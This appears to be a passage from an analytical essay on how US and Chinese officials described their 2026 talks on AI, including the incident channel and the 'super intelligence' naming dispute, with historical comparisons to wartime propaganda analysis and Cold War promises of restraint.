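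| 10 November | Bessent, New York | "no illusions" about differences with China | Shared testing practices and an alert channel |
| 19 November | Trump, APEC summit in Shenzhen | "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" | "we have to be careful" |

Two days after the September summit, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

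Trump usually expressed both concern about AI's harms and opposition to limits on it on the same occasion. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit he told foreign leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and in the same speech rejected any regulation that would stifle it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He wanted to manage certain harms without accepting a limit, much as he had said in Ireland. Quoted alone, his remark that "we have to be careful" would wrongly suggest that he had softened for his Chinese hosts.

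Trump made his mildest remarks about AI that autumn to Americans. When CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The Democrats had just won the midterms decisively, and he said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. The election moved his message at home towards caution, and his blunter refusal came in Shenzhen. The two-audience argument would lead us to expect the reverse, with reassurance abroad and talk of racing at home.

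Where leaders speak doesn't reliably show whom they are addressing. Trump was in Ireland when he talked to American reporters about beating China. Bessent made his November offer in New York, a week before he travelled to China, at the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. His listeners were American, but the offer was clearly meant for Beijing too.

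Trump's claims about China come closer to message divergence. On the morning of the September summit, he told his followers that leaving SI where it was "is China's position also". Later that day, beside Trump, Xi said that AI development must always stay "under human control" and that competition "should be kept within bounds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's openness to boundaries with Trump's resistance to them. But Xi did not offer in Washington, or earlier in Shanghai, to delay or cap any system, so Trump may have described China's position on actual limits more accurately than the difference in tone suggests.

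Six weeks later, Trump said on CBS that China had "no guardrails", so American rules would put America behind. China does require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public, although that review is largely about political content. In September Trump had told Americans not to regulate because China agreed with them, but in November his reason was that China was reckless. Neither Anews nor Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported him repeating the November accusation in front of his hosts. Leaving it out may have been courtesy, but a comparison of what leaders say at home and abroad should still note the omission.

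### Different audiences or different speakers?

American officials often say different things because they disagree with one another, not because they are addressing different audiences. The Los Angeles Times described Trump's team as divided over whether to regulate AI and how much, with Bessent favouring "modest, voluntary guardrails". If Bessent sounds milder than Trump, Beijing would have to compare what each man says at home and abroad before concluding that Washington speaks more mildly to foreigners.

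For Bessent, that check shows one real difference. In April he told a Wall Street Journal event in Washington that Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding weaknesses in software, would keep America ahead of China, as the Miami Herald reported, though he put the lead at only three to six months. In May, when he was already discussing AI guardrails with China, he told the American business channel CNBC that the administration would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By November he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices", which treats China as a partner with something to teach rather than, as in May, a recipient of American rules.

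An exchange requires more of Washington than a rollout does, so the remarks differ in substance. That may not mean American leaders were telling different audiences different things, since the remarks were six months and two summits apart and the policy could have changed. A statement by Bessent to American bankers in the same week as the November speech would be much better evidence.

Disagreement between speakers matters to a rival for a practical reason: different offices would have to keep different promises.

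- **The president** can overrule any department, and can reverse himself as easily.
- **The Treasury** runs the dialogue with China. Bessent has also worked with the 11 largest American banks on fixing the weaknesses that new models find.
- **The Commerce Department** decides on chip exports. When CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for Nvidia's H200 chip, he said that he knew nothing of them and that the decision was not his.
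- **The Justice Department** is the guardrail in Trump's account. It can prosecute a company after harm has occurred, which is different from approving a model before release.
- **The Pentagon** decides how the armed forces use AI, within the law.
- **Congress** can pass binding rules and withhold money. Its leaders have mostly sided with Trump.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that emergency legislation would lose the race to China, though he accepted that AI needed "some guardrails". In November, VOA reported, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Someone in Beijing could quote either as the American view, but Johnson spoke for the majority that then controlled the House's agenda, while Ansari was one member of the minority. Her call is better evidence of what some Democrats might propose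 after January than of what the government would accept in November.

The disagreement could be a tactic, with Treasury Secretary Bessent reassuring Beijing while the president commits to nothing. The more ordinary explanation, that the two men want somewhat different things, fits the record at least as well. A tactic of this kind would not hide the race, because the president was still announcing it on the morning Xi arrived at the White House. But Bessent's reassurances may help the government by leading Beijing to expect cooperation and put off countermeasures.

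Bessent proposed the notification mechanism on 21 September. On the 24th Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but at that day's summit he agreed to an alert channel. Bessent was still describing the plans in November. Trump's opposition had stopped any limit on development but not the channel. On this evidence, a rival should use Bessent's statements to predict what the two governments will discuss and Trump's to predict what America will give up.

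Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

### The Pentagon and "human judgment"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that told the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. He instructed them to treat slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which means that a system does not fully act as its makers intend. He also ordered officials to write contracts that let the military use companies' AI models for any lawful purpose.

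Bessent's promise in November to keep "human judgment firmly in command" seems to contradict this. He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded such an agreement.

The word "judgment" makes the contradiction smaller. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a drone over a given area for an hour, and then let it choose its own targets. American diplomats preferred "judgment" to "control" in UN talks partly for this reason. In Washington, Xi used the phrase "human control", which sounds stricter, but the ban China proposed at the UN talks was hardly more demanding.

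The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence than the wording. The company wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either, but insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. The government then labelled the company a security risk and barred it from federal work, which a federal judge later ruled illegal, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

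Beijing could reasonably ask why it should trust an unwritten promise of human involvement from a government that refused to put a similar limit into a contract at home. The best American answer is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights, and that an agreement between governments would be their decision. That is a fair answer, but it does not show that those officials would sign such an agreement.

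Trump told Fox News that barring Anthropic proved America had guardrails, but the case shows the government controlling a company rather than restraining itself.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He was discussing the Chinese army's wish to decide faster than its adversaries, but Hegseth's preference for speed creates the same risk.

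### How the rhetoric sounds in Beijing

In March 2023, Xi told delegates to a national advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. Sullivan's call for a lead "as large as possible" fits that description easily, and his assurance that the measures are tailored does little to counter it.

Commentary in state media has mostly taken the same view. Lamb (2022), an opinion writer for CGTN, China's state television network for foreign viewers, discussed Sullivan's speech together with the Biden administration's National Security Strategy and accused the strategy of an "ideological Cold War mentality". His column is weak evidence of what Chinese officials advise their leaders.

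Chinese outlets had less need to interpret Trump. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported his UN speech soberly and included his promise to lead "safely and responsibly". It also quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on AI agents "going rogue", and described American executives' calls for a slowdown. The article would leave readers thinking that Trump was isolated, even from his own industry, though it did not argue this. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures before the speech, and that neither the United States nor China had joined them. Xinhua did not mention that appeal.

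The Chinese commentators described earlier, who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, took American talk of racing as a sign of anxiety. Lamb took it as a sign of a wish to dominate. These readings lead to different predictions about what America will do if China catches up, but neither gives a reason to trust America for its frankness. America would be offering talks to slow China down in the first case and to lock in its own lead in the second.

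Xi's reply in Washington was calmer. "We do not need to avoid mentioning competition," he said, and he asked for a race in which the two countries catch up with each other instead of a fight that one must lose. He had not mentioned competition between countries in Shanghai. He may have seen no point in avoiding the subject in Washington, since the president talked about little else.

### Does racing talk make small promises believable?

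Trump's bluntness abroad might be a reason to believe his offers. He told the UN and then an audience in Shenzhen that America meant to stay ahead and would accept no international rules, whereas a government trying to lull its rival would hide its ambitions. The offers are also modest enough to suit a government that is racing, since alerts about accidents could prevent a war that nobody wants and need not delay any American model.

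The second half of the argument is stronger. A government racing to develop AI has its own reasons to want a working alert channel, so Beijing can believe that Washington wants one without trusting Washington. The further an offer goes beyond what such a government would want anyway, the less reason this argument gives Beijing to believe it.

The first half gives Trump too much credit. Beijing already knew from the chip controls and the title of his plan that America was racing, so his admission is weak evidence of whether he would be honest about something Beijing could not check. Americans could also watch his speeches abroad. Rejecting "globalist" rules in Shenzhen pleases his supporters, and he may have cared more about them than about the people in the room.

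Racing talk could even make the alerts less believable. Suppose an American laboratory's agents accidentally break into a Chinese network. To use invented figures, a prompt and honest alert might benefit Washington by 5 because it avoids a dangerous misunderstanding, and harm it by 3 because it reveals how capable the agents are, so Washington would send it. But a president who really believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" might put the harm at 8 and say nothing. The incidents Beijing most needs to hear about are likely to involve the most advanced systems, which Washington would most want to keep secret.

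If Trump did offer a limit on AI development, he would have to contradict himself in front of his supporters. He has told Americans that calls to restrain AI are a "SICK conspiracy" and that only China is happy about it. A leader who had always preached caution would not face this problem. The history of audience costs suggests that he might escape with an excuse, perhaps that America had already won. Beijing would also have to consider that his tone on guardrails changed quickly after the midterms and could change back.

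Bessent gave another reason for caution in May, when he said he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were in the lead. He may have meant that Beijing would see no need for them, or that Washington would not take part as the weaker side. Either way, he tied the talks to an American lead that he had measured in months.

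## How do the two governments describe the same meetings on AI?

Speeches to different audiences are hard to compare because the speaker, occasion and date usually differ too. When American and Chinese officials meet and each government publishes a readout, those factors are mostly the same, so any differences between the two accounts come mainly from what each government chose to tell its public.

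Comparing the two governments' accounts of a meeting shows what each wants on record and where they disagree. It doesn't by itself show message divergence, which requires two accounts from the same government, such as the Chinese and English versions of a Chinese readout, or a White House fact sheet and what US officials say about the meeting on television.

Officials also write readouts knowing that the other government will read them, so readouts resemble the public statements in the two-audience model more than private messages. Two readouts may match only because diplomats agreed on the wording in advance.

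| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Missing | Name used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to American restrictions | A joint statement | AI on both sides |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Xi affirmed the same principle | A formal agreement | AI on both sides |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI only in television interviews | The leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI | AI in the White House's list of results | AI on both sides |
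| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and a new name | A dialogue and an incident channel | The new name in the Chinese list; a definition of "incident" in both | SI in Washington, AI in Beijing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent on television: humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must stay under human control | Military decisions and chip controls in the Chinese account; any prompt American readout | SI in Washington, AI in Beijing |

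### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their readouts, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Each government reported a complaint of its own and wanted to keep talking. Washington described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", while Beijing presented the talks as carrying out what Biden and Xi had agreed in San Francisco the year before.

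Both governments also spoke of consensus. Beijing meant that the United Nations should play the central role, with rules and standards based on broad agreement among countries. Washington wanted to build "global consensus" but did not endorse the UN's role, and it avoided terms as strong as "rules". The two governments agreed on very little here, so a search for the word "consensus" would be misleading.

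The two governments' accounts may differ partly because they sent different kinds of officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs describes a slightly smaller mismatch, with China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies taking part in support of the foreign ministry. In either case, delegations that came to discuss different things could honestly write different accounts.

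In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. MacCarthy and Schonander attach less importance to it, pointing out that neither government made its own policy depend on the other's, and that the negotiators bargained over when and where to announce the principle, not over whether to follow it.

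The Lima statement is therefore easy to believe but weak evidence of restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it a good model for future understandings on AI, in which each side does what it thinks wise and says so at a joint event. Such agreements could make accidents less likely, but by design they don't require either side to give anything up.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Two days later the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, whose full title presents the deals as benefiting American workers, farmers and industry. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* summarizes it, covering topics from Boeing aircraft and beef to rare earths and North Korea, and lists nothing about AI.

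On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had still not formally announced one.

American officials had already discussed the dialogue on television, though these two texts alone suggest that Beijing wanted it and Washington was reluctant. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* described Guo as confirming what Bessent had said. The White House put the dialogue in writing in September, so leaving it out in May was a poor indication of its policy. The May text, which promoted aircraft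 orders to voters, may have had no room for AI, or the administration may have preferred not to advertise talks about guardrails.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing. He also said Xi had been "very surprised" by how well America had done. Guo described "constructive exchanges" between two leading AI powers. Xi may have said something polite about American companies that Trump remembered as astonishment, but outsiders can't check. The two accounts do show that the American government wanted its public to hear that America was well ahead, while the Chinese government wanted its public to hear that the two countries were equals with a shared responsibility.

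### One phrase with two meanings

After the May summit, both governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and concluded that the two governments meant different things by the phrase.

In Washington, "strategic stability" usually implies reducing risks between rival powers. Beijing also uses the phrase to ask the United States to respect China's "core interests", stop treating the relationship mainly as a strategic competition, and handle disputes within limits acceptable to Beijing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi linked it to the three joint communiqués that underpin relations between the two countries. Taiwan is central to Beijing's meaning. In the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important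 issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

In May the White House wrote that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments expanded the shared phrase to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang explained all three terms to reporters in Washington, and the Los Angeles Times carried his explanation in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an item from the Chinese-sponsored supplement China Watch. He said respect covers territorial integrity and core interests, and fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".

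That definition of fairness is hard to reconcile with American policy on AI. On 16 November the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A Chinese official could sincerely say this broke the September understanding, and an American official could just as sincerely reply that nobody had promised to sell chips or stop competing.

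Beijing gave much the same explanation at home as abroad, so the disagreement is between the two governments. On Chinese state radio, Diao Daming of Renmin University said that respect meant respecting each other's social system, development path and core interests, which is close to Wang's wording in Washington. He said reciprocity meant that one side could not enjoy all the rights and leave the other with all the duties. Diao is a scholar, so his words carry less authority than a minister's.

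Liu calls the ambiguity "mutually useful" because it let Trump leave with deals and Xi with a new framework for the relationship. It becomes a problem when somebody has to apply the phrase to a specific case. "Human control" could cause the same problem in an agreement on AI, because Chinese theorists use the term to include control over companies' algorithms, while American officials prefer to speak of human "judgment".

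### Washington, September 2026: one text and two names

The White House and Xinhua described the AI agreements from Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September in almost the same words. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November 2026, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same sentences, but with "AI" in place of "SI" and the next exchange "in" November instead of "by" November.

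Wording this close suggests that diplomats drafted the passage together and each government then used its own name for the technology. The two accounts match in substance on the AI dialogue, but the same documents differ on Iran. The White House reported agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), while China wrote in its list only that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

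Beijing also told its own public the same thing about AI. On that subject, the state broadcaster's Chinese list of the summit's results matches Xinhua's English version clause by clause. Both put AI seventh of eight items, just before the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

The governments' accounts differ on what to call AI. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". None of the eight Chinese items mentions this. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* noted that China neither confirmed nor denied it outright.

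When a reporter asked about the term, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of words. The spokesperson said the parties could go on exchanging views and "seek consensus" as the technology developed. A government that had already agreed to the term would hardly need to seek consensus on it, so the reply reads as a polite refusal, worded to avoid calling the White House wrong. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the reply in English, and the website of the party journal *Qiushi* published it in Chinese with the same meaning.

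Trump prefers "SI" because, he says, the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". But the Chinese 超级智能 ("super intelligence") is also the term for the far more capable machines that Xi avoids mentioning in his speeches. If Beijing had accepted the name, Chinese officials would have had to use it in every document, and might have seemed to accept that the two countries were racing to build such machines. Neither government has made this argument, but a lawyer could later argue that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely capable system, while an "AI incident" could involve any system.

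The two governments' accounts differ more on the rest of the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have more reasons to cooperate, and that they should draw on each other's strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). He also asked for AI to stay under human control. The White House's passage on SI covers the dialogue, the channel and the name, but not human control. The Chinese account reports that Trump wanted to continue the dialogue on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, but includes no view from him on human control.

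Chinese media then explained the result to readers at home. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, pointed out that Xi had spoken of both developing AI well and managing it well (发展好、管控好), whereas Chinese accounts of other joint projects usually promise only more cooperation. It interpreted "managing" as referring to abuse and loss of control, and concluded that the two countries had to fight side by side, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. On state radio, Diao said that both countries had a responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" (节奏和方向) of AI.

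"Pace" could mean slowing down, so Diao's remark comes closer to restraint than the official list does. But Diao is only one scholar, and he named no system that China should delay. Chinese commentators spoke of a joint effort, but the day after the visit ended, Trump told Americans that he did not want to "integrate" AI development with China and meant to keep the American advantage.

### The incident channel

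Both governments described the incident channel in nearly identical words, and neither defined "incident." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House left the term undefined. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

In preparatory talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Bessent later suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These dangers are serious, but listing them as topics for discussion doesn't establish when an official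 on duty should notify the other government.

The dialogue and the channel grew out of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent would lead the AI dialogue within the existing economic and trade talks and had already held a first session before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. State radio also reported that first session to Chinese listeners. In 2024, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side, and the foreign ministry had led the Chinese side.

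The new arrangement assigns AI to two men who have access to their leaders and are used to bargaining with each other. But MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and that will be harder when the same officials negotiate about trade. For example, if Beijing threatened to suspend the channel over chips, it would be using an alert system as leverage.

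The Chinese list also records an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treated this agreement and the AI channel as separate results of the summit. Neither government has said whether the AI channel or the military arrangement would handle an incident involving both AI and the armed forces, such as a military drone that ignores its operators near a foreign ship.

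Beijing also publicly presented the dialogue as a step towards the kind of global AI rules that Washington opposes. Guo called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing the technology. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The dialogue can survive this disagreement as long as the two governments only exchange information, but a proposal for a common standard would force them to confront it.

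Little had become clearer by November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism of uncertain scope. This is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel, but the wording is the newspaper's, so it does not prove that either government had retreated from that promise. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements.

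### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent, who had sat beside Trump at the start of the talks, told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

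Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua did not mention the military. Taken literally, a rule that AI must always stay under human control would cover weapons, but Xi had used the same general phrase in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September without suggesting that he was giving orders to the Chinese armed forces.

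Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and his officials may have left it out because the army objected or because nobody had worked out the details. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line, and Bessent may have described it as a military promise. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the White House had already reported in September that Xi agreed to a new name, and his foreign ministry then said only that it "respected" the name. But one precedent is weak evidence, and Bessent was there.

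Even as Bessent describes it, the promise is loose. Its first half covers "any" military decision, but its second forbids autonomy only in "major" actions, which could leave smaller ones to machines. He also did not define "involved", which could be read as loosely as "judgment" is in American weapons policy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war, and that the two countries should do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Without such scenarios, it is hard to know which decisions people must keep.

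The Lima statement applied only to nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing. Bessent's version would be a much bigger step if it were real. The two armed forces would have to change their behaviour, yet neither has received a public written version. A Chinese officer who read Xinhua would find only the familiar phrase. An American officer would still have Hegseth's order to move fast, which the Treasury Secretary has no authority to change. An interview with a business channel therefore does little to hold either government to the promise.

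### Who writes things down, and who stays silent

American officials have made several claims about what Xi agreed to in 2026, and China has not confirmed all of them. China confirmed within days Bessent's claim that the two countries would begin talks on AI. It responded politely to the claim that Xi had accepted the name "super intelligence" but did not confirm it. The claim about military decisions had no written support when VOA reported on it. American announcements about the Chinese side therefore have some value, but it isn't safe to quote them as Chinese commitments. It is better to attribute each claim to the speaker until a Chinese text confirms it.

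The Americans may prefer speech and the Chinese writing just out of habit, but the effects on a rival are the same whatever the reason. Spoken American promises can be quite specific, but they are easy to disown because no document records them. Written Chinese promises are harder to disown, but they are often so general that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

An omission from a readout is evidence of concealment only if the government is also silent in its other channels. Both governments left unpleasant subjects out of their accounts of friendly meetings but discussed them elsewhere. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen did not mention American chip controls, but Beijing had publicly opposed the new restrictions on 17 November, two days before the meeting, and had threatened countermeasures. The White House left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet while Trump was discussing arms sales to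 the island in interviews, where he called them a "negotiating chip".

A government that publishes its account of a meeting first, or alone, can choose the wording that the next meeting starts from. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had not yet published its account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The only official record then was the Chinese one, in which both sides pledged more cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

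Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. If they did agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, either government could confirm it with one sentence in its own readout of the Miami meeting, as the White House did for nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting.

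## What did such comparisons show in earlier rivalries?

For some earlier rivalries, historians can compare what a government said at home and abroad with what it was planning, because archives have opened and insiders have talked. Outsiders cannot yet check what Washington and Beijing intend to do about AI.

### Nazi broadcasts and captured files

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) studied German radio and newspapers to infer what Nazi leaders expected and intended. The political scientist Alexander George later checked the unit's work against captured German records. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George 1955) described the problem of predicting an opponent's next moves from his propaganda. George's book *Propaganda Analysis* followed in 1959.

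The CIA's review of Alexander L. George's *Propaganda Analysis* describes 20 case studies in which George reconstructed the analysts' reasoning and compared their conclusions with the historical record. The analysts had asked, for instance, whether Germany would attack in Russia in 1943 and where it expected the Allies to land in 1942.

Sometimes they inferred a plan directly from a kind of wording that had regularly gone with it. More often they first asked what the propagandists were trying to achieve, and then what the leaders must have expected for that aim to make sense.

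British analysts used the second method on the V-1 flying bomb. In 1943 Nazi propagandists promised the German public revenge for Allied bombing. The analysts assumed that the Nazis would not deliberately mislead their own people about an increase in German power, and concluded that some new weapon existed. They also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise revenge more than about three months before he could deliver it, which let them estimate when the Germans expected the weapon to be ready. The first V-1s hit England in June 1944, after delays that no one could have inferred from the broadcasts.

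The two-audience argument explains why the analysts learned something from Goebbels's words. He wanted to frighten the British, but he also needed Germans to keep trusting him, and an empty promise of revenge would have damaged their morale.

George found that most of the FCC inferences he could score against surviving records were accurate. That is encouraging, but he could not score the rest, and many of those he did score concerned what German leaders expected to happen. A method that detects expectations may be worse at detecting whether a leader will keep a promise.

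The failures had different causes. American analysts missed the signs of German concern about North Africa before the Allied landings there in November 1942. Unlike the British analysts, they had not been briefed to look for such signs, so they kept looking for German fears about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Leaders may also skip the usual propaganda build-up to protect a surprise, which leaves analysts nothing to detect beforehand. George thought the method could still help afterwards, by showing what the attacker wanted from the action.

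George also argued that analysts could learn from whether a theme appeared, as well as from how often. The CIA reviewer thought the main question was how to combine the two approaches for each problem, and saw considerable value in comparing what a government says to different audiences. Such work depends on noticing small changes and differences in wording.

American agencies kept using the method after the Second World War. *Propanal*, a US Army thesis on the method's history (Terrazas 2021), reports that on 1 November 1950 analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered Korea. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers", but the real number was well over 100,000. The campaign was probably informative because China was preparing its people for war, much as Goebbels had been preparing Germans for the V-1.

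The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence held that analysts should draw conclusions only about the propaganda itself, and called further inferences "dangerous" and "hazardous". The monitoring service also warned readers of its reports to test inferences from propaganda against other evidence. Silence was especially hard to interpret. Before the Allies landed in Italy in 1943, monitors found no sign in German broadcasts that Germany expected the landings, but a government that expected them might also have said nothing.

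### Four promises of restraint

George's analysts were mostly trying to predict attacks. To see how well consistency indicates that a promise of restraint is sincere, we need cases in which a government made such a promise and later evidence showed whether it meant it. The table gives one case for each combination of consistency and sincerity.

| | Government meant the restraint | Government did not mean it |
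|---|---|---|
| **Consistent messages** | Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces, 1986–1991 | The Soviet promise not to make biological weapons, 1972–1992 |
| **Divergent messages** | Kennedy's promise to remove missiles from Turkey, 1962–1963 | The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, 1982 (disputed) |

#### Gorbachev's cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet Communist Party's congress in February 1986 that military forces should be limited to what was reasonably adequate for defence, but that the limit also depended on American behaviour. He made a similar case in private before his summit with Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik that October, warning the Politburo that the Soviet Union lacked the means for a new arms race and would lose it, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev.

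On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev made a specific version of the same argument abroad. He told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years, without waiting for a treaty, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The cuts took place, and by mid-1991 the last Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 intermediate-range missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with each side's inspectors watching.

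The Soviet economy needed the cuts, which made Gorbachev's promise easier to believe. They can still be considered restraint, because the Soviet state would probably not have accepted them under another leader. Many senior officers opposed cutting forces unilaterally, and a different general secretary might well have sided with them.

A cautious American in 1987 could still have doubted Gorbachev's speeches, consistent as they were, because Soviet military spending kept rising in his first years in office, by the CIA's estimates. He did not announce a cut in the defence budget, of about 14%, until January 1989. Budgets are in principle a better guide to a leader's intentions than speeches, but five-year plans, existing contracts and reluctant generals can keep spending rising for years after a leader changes course.

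#### Kennedy's secret promise

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Attorney General Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet Union had demanded that the United States withdraw its 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Robert Kennedy said that the president would remove the Jupiters within four or five months, but that the arrangement had to stay secret. When Dobrynin later brought a letter from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back.

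At home, the government denied any such deal. President Kennedy told his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, by telephone that he had not agreed to the trade over Turkey. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a congressional committee the same thing. His testimony was false, although testimony to Congress usually deserves extra weight.

The Americans dismantled the last Jupiter missile in Turkey in April 1963. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, played down the arrangement to remove the missiles. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy aide who had edited the book, admitted that he had removed the explicit promise from it.

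In this case, an analyst who took the president's contradictions as a sign of bad faith would have been wrong. Kennedy contradicted himself because he meant to keep the promise and feared what Congress, voters and America's allies would do if they heard of it. Secrecy may even have strengthened the promise, because if he had broken it, Khrushchev could have revealed it and embarrassed him in front of them all.

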